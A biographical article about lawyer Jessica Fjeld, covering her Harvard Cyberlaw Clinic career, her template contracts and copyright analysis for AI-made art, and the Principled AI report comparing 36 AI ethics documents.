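# Jessica Fjeld: career and work on technology law, AI-made art and AI governance

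## Education, legal practice and teaching at Harvard

Jessica Fjeld is an American lawyer and poet who works on technology, human rights and the law of creative work. As of January 2026, her Berkman Klein Center profile listed her as managing director of the De|Center, a nonprofit that promotes designing technology around the users most at risk of harm from it. It also listed her as an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. As of August 2026, the *Team* page of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic listed her as an adviser. Students at the clinic, supervised by lawyers, give free legal help on technology matters.

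Fjeld taught and practised at that clinic from 2016 until some point between June 2023 and spring 2024, for most of that time as its assistant director. Her best-known work on AI comes from those years: template contracts for AI-made art, and the 2020 Principled AI report, which compared 36 published statements of AI principles. Many online biographies still give the clinic post as current, including two undated pages titled *Jessica Fjeld*, one from OpenGlobalRights and the other a speaker page from the BYU Copyright Symposium.

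### Education and early practice

Fjeld earned a BA at Columbia University and a JD at Columbia Law School. In law school she was a Hamilton Fellow and a James Kent Scholar, both academic distinctions, and managing editor of the *Journal of Law and the Arts*. She also has an MFA in poetry from the University of Massachusetts. Her biographies list the degrees without years, so it is unclear whether she earned the MFA before or after law school.

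Her first legal job was as an associate at Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, a large law firm, where she worked on corporate transactions. She then joined the legal department of the WGBH Educational Foundation, a public television and radio broadcaster in Boston that makes programmes for PBS. She advised on intellectual property for many WGBH productions and for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a collection of historic public radio and television. Such an archive has to establish who holds the rights in old recordings before it can put them online. Digital archives remained among Fjeld's clients and interests at Harvard.

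In July 2016 the Cyberlaw Clinic (2016) advertised for a clinical instructor and one or two fellows, and on 18 October it announced that Fjeld had taken the instructor's job. *Welcome Clinical Instructor Jessica Fjeld!* (Cyberlaw Clinic, 2016) described WGBH's legal team as "good friends and frequent collaborators". The clinic expected her to work with students on intellectual property, media and entertainment, and freedom of expression.

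### How the clinic works

Jonathan Zittrain and Charles Nesson, who also founded the Berkman Klein Center, created the Cyberlaw Clinic in the 1999–2000 academic year. According to Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20*, the clinic began with a handful of students from Zittrain's internet law course, at the height of the fights over copyright and file-sharing. Copyright is still a good part of its docket, which now also includes privacy, speech and other rights questions. Its clients are mostly individuals, small startups, nonprofits and academics, and occasionally government bodies.

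A prospective client of the Cyberlaw Clinic starts by filling in its *Prospective Client Intake Form*, which the clinic uses to judge whether it can help and to check for conflicts of interest. Under the form's terms, sending it creates no lawyer-client relationship, and the clinic remains free to represent someone else in the same matter. Nothing in the form is confidential, and confidentiality begins only when the clinic formally accepts the client. The clinic may turn the person away or refer them to an outside lawyer, who then takes on the case without the clinic.

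Students work on the Cyberlaw Clinic's projects for three, four or five credits, which means an average of 12, 16 or 20 hours a week. They need no technical background, and the instructors ask about their interests and experience when assigning projects. The clinic's enrolment notice, *HLS Students* (2025), lists recent projects that include advice to a documentary filmmaker on a streaming licence and a comment on AI regulation, which the clinic filed with the National Institute of Standards and Technology for a group of computer science professors. The clinic also writes amicus briefs, which offer a court arguments from someone outside the lawsuit. But a lot of the work is private counselling and contract drafting that the public never sees, so Fjeld's published memos, templates and filings are only part of her practice.

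A clinical instructor is the supervising lawyer responsible for the students' work. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Opportunity* (2019), a notice for a post like the one Fjeld first held, the instructor meets students regularly, watches them deal with clients, reviews their drafts and makes sure that the client gets professional representation. Applicants needed at least three years in practice, and they had to belong to the Massachusetts bar or be able to join it immediately through membership in another state's bar.

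Instructors also shape what the clinic takes on. In an undated advertisement for the same job, Harvard Law School asks them to develop clients and projects from their own expertise and contacts. Kendra Albert, a former instructor, said at the clinic's 25th anniversary that cyberlaw had come to mean "anything that involves a computer and that the instructor wants to work on". The remark was partly a joke, but it helps explain how a clinic with roots in the copyright fights of the 1990s developed a practice in AI-made art.

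Students doing casework must also take a two-credit seminar, which covers the relevant law, practical exercises and professional ethics. It includes "case rounds", in which students present their matters to one another and receive comments.

Besides being a clinical instructor, Fjeld was the clinic's assistant director and a lecturer on law. The assistant director helps the managing director run the clinic's practice and teaching. Lecturer on law is a teaching appointment at the law school, and clinic staff received it when they taught the seminar. Vivek Krishnamurthy, the clinic's human rights lawyer, became a lecturer on law in 2016 when he was about to co-teach the seminar, and Fjeld became one in 2017 for the same reason.

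The law school hires the clinic's staff and gives students credit for their work, but the clinic is based at the Berkman Klein Center, whose community includes social scientists, artists, activists and technologists. Clinic lawyers also take part in the Center's research. When the Center launched an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI in 2017, the clinic formed the strand on algorithms and justice. The Principled AI report started as a clinic project in 2019. Fjeld, whose background was in corporate deals and public television, could therefore move into AI governance without changing jobs.

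### From instructor to adviser

The Cyberlaw Clinic named Fjeld acting assistant director and lecturer on law on 28 August 2017, ten months after announcing her arrival (*Welcoming Kendra Albert and Kicking Off the 2017-18 Academic Year!*, 2017). On 31 August 2018, the Cyberlaw Clinic (2018) announced that she was now assistant director and would take "a central role in managing our program". By then she was helping to lead the copyright practice and advising individuals and startups, many of them in media and the arts. The clinic expected more than thirty students that autumn and listed art-generating AI among its busiest subjects. Fjeld also joined the board of the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, civil society groups, academics and investors that protects users' free expression and privacy.

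The same announcement said that Krishnamurthy was leaving to return to private practice after four years of work on human rights and civil liberties. Harvard Law School's *A milestone in the pioneering work of the Cyberlaw Clinic* reports that Fjeld arrived from intellectual property law and took over the social justice practice "when its director moved on". The article does not name the director, but it was probably Krishnamurthy, since the dates and the subject fit.

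Fjeld's posts on the clinic's blog broadened in the same way. The first two, from January and April 2017, discuss copyright issues in a Copyright Office report on consumer products that run on software and in a federal court appeal. From July 2018, the subjects include a data protection bill in Pakistan and internet shutdowns in Indonesia. Copyright work continued, with the AI art templates dating from February 2019, but work for human rights clients was now regular too.

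At the anniversary event on 28 March 2025, Fjeld said the clinic had "always focused on real people and real harms first". She argued that public interest technology lawyers should address inequality directly, because people do not all start from the same place when they deal with technology and law. According to the article, the social justice practice is a major influence on her present job.

Fjeld left her clinic post sometime between June 2023 and March 2024. The Berkman Klein Center still described her as the clinic's assistant director in June 2023. A copy of the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Staff* page that includes the spring 2024 teaching fellows lists her among the advisers, and the clinic's enrolment notice for events in March 2024 leaves her off the teaching team. The Center's profile also mentions an undated period as senior adviser there. By the time of the 2025 anniversary, she was managing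 director of the De|Center. That May she published an essay there calling on technologists and lawyers in social movements to work together. The Berkman Klein Center announced the essay in *Calling All Technologists* (2025).

Harvard's web pages are inconsistent on several of these points. An older version of the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Staff* page, still online in August 2026, lists Fjeld as senior clinical instructor, assistant director and lecturer on law. It also lists an administrator who joined in 2022, so it dates from that year or later and most likely gives the titles Fjeld held near the end of her time there. The anniversary article loosely calls her a "former Clinic Director", but she was the assistant director, and Christopher Bavitz is the clinic's managing director.

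Sources differ on whether Fjeld is still involved with the Global Network Initiative. The clinic's team page still listed her as a board member in August 2026, but according to the Center's profile, which uses the past tense, she represented the Center there "for many years". The profile is the more reliable source because it includes her De|Center job, which the clinic's biography omits. The clinic's sentence about the board is also identical to the one it used in spring 2024, although the page now lists the teaching fellows for 2026.

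### Teaching

The clinic seminar was Fjeld's main course. She began co-teaching it with Bavitz in autumn 2017, and her profile at the Center lists it for six terms between autumn 2019 and spring 2023. She is the only teacher named for spring 2020. In winter 2019 she also joined Bavitz, Albert and Mason Kortz, another clinic lawyer, for a guest session on practising technology law in the public interest. The session was part of the Harvard course "Lawyering for Justice in the United States", and Open Casebook's *Cyberlaw and Practicing Tech Law in the Public Interest* collects the course readings.

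Clinic students write constantly and for very different readers, so in 2018 the staff wrote an internal style guide to make the clinic's publications consistent and help students become better legal writers. Fjeld (2019) explained in *Cyberlaw Clinic Style Guide* that the drafters had drawn on classics such as Strunk and White and on guides that others had shared freely online. After using its own guide for a full academic year, the clinic also shared it, releasing it on 13 August 2019 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit.

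The guide offers general, practical advice on clear and persuasive writing, editing and proofreading, with sections on drafting emails and writing for courts. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Cyberlaw Clinic Releases Fall 2019 Style Guide* (2019), the guide's appendices give step-by-step instructions for checking defined terms (words to which a contract gives a fixed meaning) and running a redline (a marked-up comparison of two versions of a document). Both tasks are routine in the kind of transactional work Fjeld did at the start of her career.

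In autumn 2022 Fjeld taught "Right-Respecting Tech Amidst Authoritarianism and Conflict". According to the course description, governments and other groups with authoritarian leanings can use technology as a weapon as they try to gain or keep power, and they and others fight over the internet. The subject is close to that of the De|Center, where Fjeld now works on adapting everyday tools, such as messaging apps, for people who face persecution by the police and other arms of the state.

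Fjeld's other course from these years was a reading group that drew on her poetry, "Thinking like Yourself: Poetry, Law, and Social Justice". She led it at the law school in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023. She wrote *Redwork* (BOAAT Press, 2018) and several chapbooks (short poetry collections), and has won the Discovery Prize of the 92nd Street Y and *Boston Review* and awards from the Poetry Society of America.

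The title is a response to the saying that law school teaches people to think like a lawyer. Fjeld wanted to ask who that lawyer is. In *I'd love it if poetry was required reading for law school*, a Harvard Law School video for National Poetry Month, she described poetry as a "way to get inside other people's heads and other people's experiences". The 2022 group read poets who were also lawyers, poetry about conflict and its aftermath, and poets writing on racial justice and the climate crisis. Its reading list included Terrance Hayes's *American Sonnets for My Past and Future Assassin*.

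The Berkman Klein Center's *Thinking like Yourself* (2023) sets out the plan for that year's reading group. Fjeld chose work by Reginald Dwayne Betts, Joy Harjo, Claudia Rankine, Wallace Stevens and Monica Youn for the first three sessions, and she and the students were to pick the remaining readings together as their questions developed. Betts, Stevens and Youn all trained as lawyers. The poems were a way into ideas such as equity and governance, and into areas of law including criminal justice and emerging technology. The group appears once more in the law school's catalogue, in Harvard Law School's *Thinking like Yourself*, with six meetings between January and April 2024. The entry lists no instructor, so it is unclear whether Fjeld kept teaching the group after leaving the clinic's staff.

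## Copyright and contracts for art made with AI

A painting usually has one author, who owns the copyright, which is the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it and sell copies. AI-made art can involve many people who have never met. Some made the works that a model learned from, others wrote the software or trained the model, and someone else may have used it to make the picture. From about 2017, Fjeld and a clinic colleague, Mason Kortz, advised clients on their rights and liabilities in such projects. They did most of this work for a small community of artists and programmers, because image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion only reached the general public in 2022.

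### The four parts of an AI artwork

Fjeld and Kortz wrote *A Legal Anatomy of AI-generated Art* to give lawyers and their clients a common vocabulary. The first part, published on 21 November 2017 in the online digest of Harvard's *Journal of Law and Technology*, describes how an AI system makes art. The second part discusses how the rights in the different elements interact and offers tips for lawyers who draft licences or handle disputes. The clinic had seen people negotiate without a shared understanding of the system and end up with vague agreements or unnecessary conflicts. Usually both sides were reasonable and open to compromise but unclear about what they were bargaining over.

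The anatomy separates the inputs, the learning program, the trained model and the outputs. Inputs are the images, music or text the system learns from. Each may have a different owner, and old works may have none. Training makes copies of the inputs, so a developer needs either permission or a legal exception.

The learning program is the code that finds patterns in the inputs. Copyright protects code much as it protects text, but owning a program doesn't normally mean owning what other people make with it. Fjeld commented on such a dispute on CBS News in June 2021. The artist Robbie Barrat had put art-generating code online, and the French collective Obvious used it to make *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial Intelligence Evolves to Creating Art* (2021), Fjeld said that Barrat had an argument for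 owning part of the work, but that everything was still in dispute. That argument is difficult if Barrat contributed only software.

Running the learning program on the inputs produces the trained model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers. It is unsettled whether copyright protects those numbers, but the person who chose the inputs and supervised the training may feel entitled to a share in whatever the model makes. The output is the finished picture, text or piece of music. Whoever runs the model influences the output through prompts and settings, and by choosing which results to keep.

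In *Comment Submission Pursuant to Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, Fjeld and Kortz (2020) used the anatomy to give the US Patent and Trademark Office a list of possible authors: the owner of the inputs, the owner of the learning code, the person who trains the model and the person who runs it. These roles can belong to one person or to four strangers. Fjeld and Kortz complained that the Copyright Office required a human author but gave no helpful guidance on which of these people, alone or in combination, would qualify.

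Later scholars have divided the process into more stages. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) separates the "base" model from the service that a company later builds on it, because companies and users make legally important choices at each stage. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), like Fjeld and Kortz, lists four possible owners of an output, but its four are the artists behind the training data, a company in the supply chain, the user and no one. Fjeld and Kortz left out "no one", although they knew that the Copyright Office refused to register works made without human creative input. The possibility that no one owns an output has since become much more important.

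### The template agreements

Fjeld and Kortz explained why they favoured contracts in a talk on 22 May 2018, "Art that Imitates Art". According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, forward-thinking contracts can spare developers and artists from having their rights decided by a legal system that is "often notoriously backwards-looking". The parties can agree on the result beforehand, instead of leaving a court to settle a later dispute under a statute written with other technology in mind. They don't have to know who owns what, since each can grant the other whatever rights they turn out to have.

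The clinic had already published a legal guide for artists, *The Cyberlaw Guide to Protest Art*, in January 2018. It covers the main areas of law that affect protest art online and, according to the Berkman Klein Center, explains why the law works as it does. The AI templates, released on 4 February 2019, also gave artists documents to sign.

In *Template License and Collaboration Agreements for AI Art*, Fjeld (2019) presented two template agreements as the practical follow-up to the anatomy. Sarah Schwettmann and SJ Klein of MIT contributed to the drafting. The agreements cover what the clinic considered the two most common situations. The licence is for someone who wants to use existing art, music or writing as inputs, for instance as training data. The collaboration agreement is for two or more people who build, train and run a system together. A how-to guide explains the drafters' choices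 and lists the information users must fill in.

The templates encourage but do not require the parties to release their outputs under Creative Commons or similar open licences. Fjeld's reason was that people who make AI art tend to collaborate and depend on one another's work. The clinic dedicated the templates to the public domain and invited users to share improvements on the code-sharing site GitHub.

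Lawyers still give similar advice, with the same reasoning as the 2018 talk, for much larger deals in a market that barely existed then. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* recommends that a licence for training data expressly state what the developer may do, what each side promises about its rights, who pays if a promise proves false and who gets the outputs. The agreement should work however the courts rule on whether training needs permission.

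### Who owns the output, if anyone

In September 2018 Fjeld told Artsy, an online art marketplace and magazine, that it was "far more interesting" to ask which people acquire rights in the outputs of AI software than whether the software could own them (Berkman Klein Center, *When art created by artificial intelligence sells, who gets paid?*, 2018). US courts have since rejected an attempt to name software as an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture generated by Thaler's "Creativity Machine". According to CALI's *Chapter 14*, the application named the machine as the author and claimed the copyright for Thaler as its owner, much as an employer owns what an employee makes. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, an appeals court upheld it in March 2025, and the Supreme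 Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2026.

Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, so the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute. The Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, the Office concluded that existing law can deal with the question and that artists don't lose protection by using AI as an aid. Copyright covers the human expression in a mixed work, but not material that AI generated alone or with too little human control over the expression.

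*(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) concludes that copyright protection remains unavailable for output in which the AI system carries out the user's idea from prompts. In September 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's prize-winning *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although Allen reported entering at least 624 prompts in Midjourney. He would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated.

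Artists who rework AI output have had more success registering copyright. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected and arranged AI-generated pieces. *Copyright law 'struggling' to parse AI's ascendancy* (Beyer, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel where a speaker named Silbey called the evidence submitted for the registration "an amazing lawyering moment". The panel advised artists to document their own contributions. Bavitz, who still runs the clinic, welcomed the limits on copyright in AI-generated work.

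So the answer to Fjeld's 2018 question is often that none of these people acquires a copyright. This weakens the case for contracts but doesn't defeat it. KJK's *Who Owns AI-Generated Work?* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that standard clauses transferring ownership have "nothing to convey" when the output has no meaningful human authorship. Contracts can still restrict the use of such outputs, as the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Copyright and generative AI* notes, but they bind only the people who agree to them.

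The same problem affects the open licences preferred in the templates. A Creative Commons licence relies on copyright, so its conditions, such as giving credit, have no legal force if the work has no copyright.

### An invented example: a painter, a developer and a gallery

Suppose a painter gives a developer 200 scans of the painter's own work. The developer trains a model on them, enters prompts until it generates a picture they both like, and has it printed. A gallery sells the print for $2,000 and keeps half. The people and figures are made up, but the law is US law as of late 2026.

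If nobody has signed anything, the painter still owns the copyright in the 200 paintings. Giving the developer the scans probably implied permission to train on them, but the two could easily disagree about whether this covered commercial sales or a second model. The developer has the model and owns any code they wrote for it. They probably have no copyright in the generated picture, because they only wrote prompts and chose a result.

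The painter could claim that the print infringes the paintings, but the print would have to be "substantially similar" to protected elements of one of them. Copyright does not protect ideas or styles, as *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, and most AI outputs do not meet that standard. If the print merely looks like something the painter might have done, the developer can probably keep the whole $1,000.

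A licence could change that. The painter might allow training for this one model, forbid the developer to pass it on, and ask for 30 per cent of the developer's income from prints. The painter would then get $300 from the first sale without having to prove resemblance. If the painter also helped to train the model and choose the pictures, a collaboration agreement would suit them better. It could settle who approves sales, whose names appear on the print and who keeps the model if the painter and developer stop working together. (These example terms do not come from the clinic's templates.) The gallery would need its own agreement, since a contract between the painter and developer wouldn't bind it.

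If a poster shop photographs the print and sells copies, a contract between the painter and the developer can't stop it, because the shop has made no promise to anyone. If there is no copyright in the picture, the shop has infringed nothing unless its posters also reproduce protected parts of a painting. The painter and the developer would be in a stronger position if one of them had substantially reworked the picture by hand and kept a record of it, because copyright would then cover that person's contribution. An agreement drafted in 2026 should probably say which of them will rework the picture and keep the record.

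### Training on other people's work

Obtaining a licence is manageable for one painter and 200 scans, but much harder for the datasets behind general-purpose image generators. Fjeld and Kortz recognised this in January 2020, when they noted that a dataset could contain tens of thousands of works. They worried that training without permission might infringe copyright, and that the law might treat outputs as adaptations of the inputs and give them to the owners of the inputs. People would then have little reason to make or sell AI art.

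Their solution was a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work if they paid a fee approved by statute or by a court, and the licence could also give them the right to sell the outputs. US law already has a compulsory licence that lets musicians record a song without the songwriter's consent if they pay. Original artists would earn money from training, and developers wouldn't have to negotiate over each work.

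The comment cites CryptoKitties, a blockchain game in which players pay to "breed" their digital cats with other people's, as evidence that such a system could succeed. The comparison is weak because the owner of a CryptoKitty decides whether to offer it for breeding, while a compulsory licence would take that decision away from artists.

Consent was one of the main issues three years later, when the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, DeviantArt and Midjourney on 13 January 2023. According to VICE's *Artists Are Suing Over Stable Diffusion Stealing Their Work for AI Art*, they alleged that the companies' tools depended on billions of copyrighted images scraped from the internet. Williams (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Artists’ Intellectual Property*, records that their lawyers objected to the use of artists' work "without consent, credit, or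 compensation". Fjeld and Kortz's scheme would have compensated artists without requiring their consent.

Fjeld told BuzzFeed News that cases like the artists' lawsuit were a little hard to predict "because the technology isn't well understood", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet The Three Artists Behind A Landmark Lawsuit Against AI Art Generators* (2023). In June 2023, Fjeld and 13 others published "Art and the science of generative AI" in *Science*. The article describes generative AI as a new artistic medium and includes ownership and credit among the subjects that need research.

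Three of the 14 expanded on the legal questions for a general audience in *Generative AI is a Minefield for Copyright Law* (Mahari, Fjeld and Epstein, 2023), published in The Conversation. They asked whether artists should be paid for training data, who owns the results and whether refining prompts is a form of creative expression. They compared generative AI to cameras and Photoshop, as a tool that opens image-making to more people, but saw a difference in its reliance on training data, which makes it hard to trace a creative contribution back to one artist. This is also a practical problem for any scheme that pays artists according to how much their work contributed.

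In October 2023 the judge in the artists' case, William Orrick, dismissed much of the complaint but let Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying works for training proceed, as The Illusion of More's *AI “Training” Still an Open Copyright Question* describes. In August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims in an amended complaint to go forward, including those against Midjourney and DeviantArt. Neither decision settled whether the training was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

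Other judges reached that question in 2025 and gave different answers. In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own search tool. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the developer, but wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful because a flood of AI-generated works could damage the market for the originals. All three cases were about text, so it is uncertain whether courts will treat images the same way.

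In its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training, the Copyright Office also concluded that some uses would be fair use and others would not. It recommended letting voluntary licensing develop without government intervention for now, which is closer to Fjeld's templates than to the compulsory licence. *AI Licensing*, a list kept by the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, includes agreements across many creative fields, and many more are confidential.

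## Comparing AI principles, and Fjeld's views on AI governance

In early 2018, while Fjeld and Kortz were writing about AI-made art, governments, companies and advocacy groups were publishing one AI principles document after another. Fjeld collected them as browser tabs and printouts. The same vocabulary kept coming up, but she couldn't tell how similar the documents really were or which were outliers. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, she recalled wanting "some kind of yardstick."

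The Center's AI ethics and governance initiative, which it ran with the MIT Media Lab, drew Fjeld to the subject. In June 2021 she was a guest on *Convergence, Ep4*, the Harvard Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program's podcast on technology and dispute resolution, and said that about three years earlier she had thought about AI governance "not at all".

The team published a draft chart in June 2019. Hannah Hilligoss (2019), in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, wrote that it covered 32 documents, with up to 80 pieces of information on each, including who wrote it, when and for whom. Some of the documents were framed as ethics and others drew on human rights law, and the team wanted to know whether this difference affected their content. The draft already had the eight themes of the final paper.

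The team promised the paper for that summer but finished it in January 2020. By then, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents. Fjeld's four co-authors were Nele Achten, Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. The paper is dated 15 January, and Fjeld presented it five days later at Korea University in Seoul, according to Open Net Korea's *Open Net Hosts “AI, Ethics & Data Governance”* (2020).

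### How the comparison works

Nobody had a complete list of AI principles documents to sample from, and there were far more than 36. A United Nations roadmap put the number of sets at more than 160, according to *Ethics in Action Panel*, McAlee's account of an April 2021 discussion at the University of Notre Dame. Fjeld and her co-authors chose prominent documents that readers were likely to treat as reference points, with as much variety as possible in type of author, region and date. Each document had to set out in general terms how people should develop, use and govern AI.

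The researchers then read each document and recorded, or "coded", which principles it contained. They identified 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes. The safety and security theme, for example, has four principles: safety, security, security by design (protection that engineers build in from the start) and predictability. A document counts towards a theme if it includes at least one of the theme's principles.

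| Theme | Principles in the theme | Documents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 36 (100%) |
| Privacy | 8 | 35 (97%) |
| Accountability | 10 | 35 (97%) |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 34 (94%) |
| Safety and security | 4 | 29 (81%) |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | 28 (78%) |
| Human control of technology | 3 | 25 (69%) |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 25 (69%) |

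The percentages depend partly on how the authors sorted principles into themes. A document can count towards accountability in ten ways, from impact assessments to a right of appeal, but towards human control in only three, which may explain some of the gap between 97 and 69 per cent.

The accompanying chart is a wheel in which each document is a spoke and each theme is a ring. The size of the dot where they cross shows how much of the theme the document covers. For example, a document that covers safety and predictability but not security or security by design has two of the four safety and security principles, so it scores 50 per cent and gets a medium-sized dot. A document with all four gets the largest dot. Another ring marks the documents that refer to human rights.

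The wheel makes it easy to spot a document that neglects a subject, but a bigger dot doesn't mean a stronger commitment, because one vague sentence on safety counts as much as a page of testing requirements. Comparing dots on different rings is also risky, because a single principle makes up 33 per cent of human control but only 10 per cent of accountability.

### The "normative core"

Fjeld and colleagues called the eight themes a "normative core", meaning standards shared by very different authors. Besides the high percentages, they noted that the documents covering all eight themes tended to be the more recent ones. They took this as a sign that the conversation was converging, "at least among the communities responsible for the development of these documents", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta analysis shows AI ethics principles emphasize human rights*.

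The trend supports this careful claim, but it can't show whether the people who wrote the principles reached the same conclusions independently. Anyone drafting principles in 2019 had probably read some from 2017 and may simply have included whatever was in them.

The co-authors acknowledged that their choice of documents was subjective. They also warned against reading the chart as a ranking, since a document that covers more themes isn't necessarily better, and an organisation may have good reason to concentrate on one problem. They wrote that a set of principles is "unlikely to be more than gently persuasive" without laws, policies and professional habits to support it.

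Of the 36 documents, 23 (64 per cent) mention human rights, but only five use international human rights law as their overall framework. According to VentureBeat, four of the five civil society documents and seven of the eight from companies mention human rights, but only six of the 13 from governments do. The companies' figure is probably less encouraging than VentureBeat found it, because a company can mention human rights without taking on any new duty.

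The draft chart put the share at just under half. The four extra documents can't account for the rise, because even if all four mentioned human rights, the total would be at most 19 of 36. The team must also have replaced some documents or changed what it counted as a reference. So the 64 per cent figure depends on choices that the chart doesn't show.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI governance has, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights as an existing baseline, and that many statements of principle treat them as one aspect of ethics. This is compatible with the numbers, since only five of the 23 documents that mention human rights build on them, and the other 18 roughly fit Chatham House's description.

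### Criticisms and larger reviews

Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, argued that different groups define the same principles differently and disagree even more about what it takes to carry them out. They wrote in September 2019, before the final paper, and were criticizing AI ethics principles in general, but their objection also applies to the eight themes, and the 36 documents support it.

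All 36 documents call for some form of fairness. Some propose forbidding biased datasets, others call for more diverse development teams, and others call for using AI to uncover and correct existing discrimination. A company could do any one of these and ignore the other two. The 100 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of which subjects the documents' writers thought they had to mention, but very little evidence of what they would agree to do. Fjeld and colleagues discuss such differences in the text, but the wheel can't show them.

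The gaps in the sample are at least as serious, and Fjeld has often pointed them out. Despite having a multilingual team, the researchers found no document from Africa that met their definition, although they knew Kenya's government was working on one. At the Notre Dame discussion, Fjeld said that most of the documents came from North America and Europe, and that large regions "likely to be highly impacted by AI" were poorly represented.

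Documents from those regions might have changed the themes as well as the percentages. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, told the same audience that debates in the global south centre on inclusion and education. He said 30 per cent of Brazilians had no internet access and 40 per cent had no bank account, so technology such as facial recognition might bring more people into society. The Principled AI report lists access to technology as one of its 47 principles, under promotion of human values. Another speaker, John Havens, said the engineering body IEEE had added material on Shinto, Ubuntu and other traditions after complaints that its draft principles were very Western, as McAlee reports.

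The other common complaint is about enforcement. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the German think tank that published Saslow and Lorenz's paper, called self-regulation through ethical principles too weak and wanted the debate to move to human rights. Fjeld and her co-authors agreed that it was weak but saw principles as a useful starting place for governance. Three years later, the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023) described the same problem, with companies that couldn't easily work out what to do and governments unsure how to regulate amid a "plethora of commitments".

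Two larger reviews found many of the same subjects. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency came up in 73 documents (87 per cent), justice and fairness in 68 (81 per cent), and privacy in 47 (56 per cent). No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely in how they interpreted shared principles. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents using 17 principles, and transparency and fairness were again among the most common.

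Larger samples show broadly the same subjects as the Principled AI report, but the percentages differ. Privacy appears in 97 per cent of the documents in the report and 56 per cent of those in Jobin and colleagues' review, probably because the two teams used different samples and coded them differently. The Principled AI percentages are therefore best cited as figures for 36 prominent documents.

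SSRN, an online repository for research papers, lists 30,991 downloads of Fjeld and colleagues' paper, a large number for a work of this kind.

### Fjeld's own views

Fjeld used the report in an argument about regulation barely a week after it came out. On 20 January 2020, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed regulation and suggested Google's principles as a template. Brad Smith of Microsoft made a similar case at the World Economic Forum that week. Zakrzewski (2020) wrote in the *Washington Post* article *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* that executives liked regulation as long as they could set the terms.

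Replying in Fast Company on 23 January, Fjeld agreed that it was time for governments to step in and build on existing principles. She argued that law grows out of social norms, and that the overlap between the documents suggested that norms for AI were emerging. She described the principles as a map, but added that "even a perfect map doesn't make the journey for you". She objected to relying on the biggest companies for guidance, which she compared to "asking the fox for guidance on henhouse security procedures". The Berkman Klein Center's *Google and Microsoft shouldn’t decide how technology is regulated* (2020) highlighted this comparison. Fjeld thought regulators should instead consult a wider range of documents and then decide, for example, which of the competing versions of fairness to require.

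In the report, companies' principles mention human rights more often than governments' do, and the figures don't show that companies write worse principles than anyone else. Fjeld's objection is stronger as a point about interests, because a dominant company can sincerely favour fairness and still prefer the version that burdens it least. The wider set of documents she prefers still leaves out much of the world.

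In a February 2020 interview with the magazine *Workflow*, "Can AI be virtuous?", Fjeld again singled out the "convergence around general themes", according to the Berkman Klein Center. On 31 March she discussed the subject with Ryan Budish, a colleague at the Center who had belonged to the expert group that proposed AI principles for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their topics included the general landscape and the work of drafting and carrying out principles, according to the Center's *In Principle and in Practice* (2020).

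By June 2021 Fjeld was less interested in what the documents had in common than in which groups had not written any. She told the Harvard Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program's podcast that since the report she had concentrated on opening the discussion to marginalised and Indigenous people and others whom AI affects. She saw AI as mainly an efficiency tool, which lets an organisation do what it already does faster and on a larger scale. A program that replaces a social services caseworker, for example, can get through far more cases in a day. She argued that governments and companies look for efficiencies first where marginalised people will feel the effects, so those people are likely to bear more of the consequences. She gave no figures, and the argument applies better to welfare offices than to, say, an author using a chatbot.

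She also distinguished equality from equity. The podcast's host had read from John Perry Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", a 1990s manifesto that imagined an online world open to everyone without prejudice. Fjeld found it moving but flawed. She thought giving everyone a platform was not enough if women and people of colour faced a great deal of intimidation when they used it. For her, equity means providing the support that lets them speak. It also means providing decent internet connections and content moderation in countries such as Myanmar as well as in rich ones.

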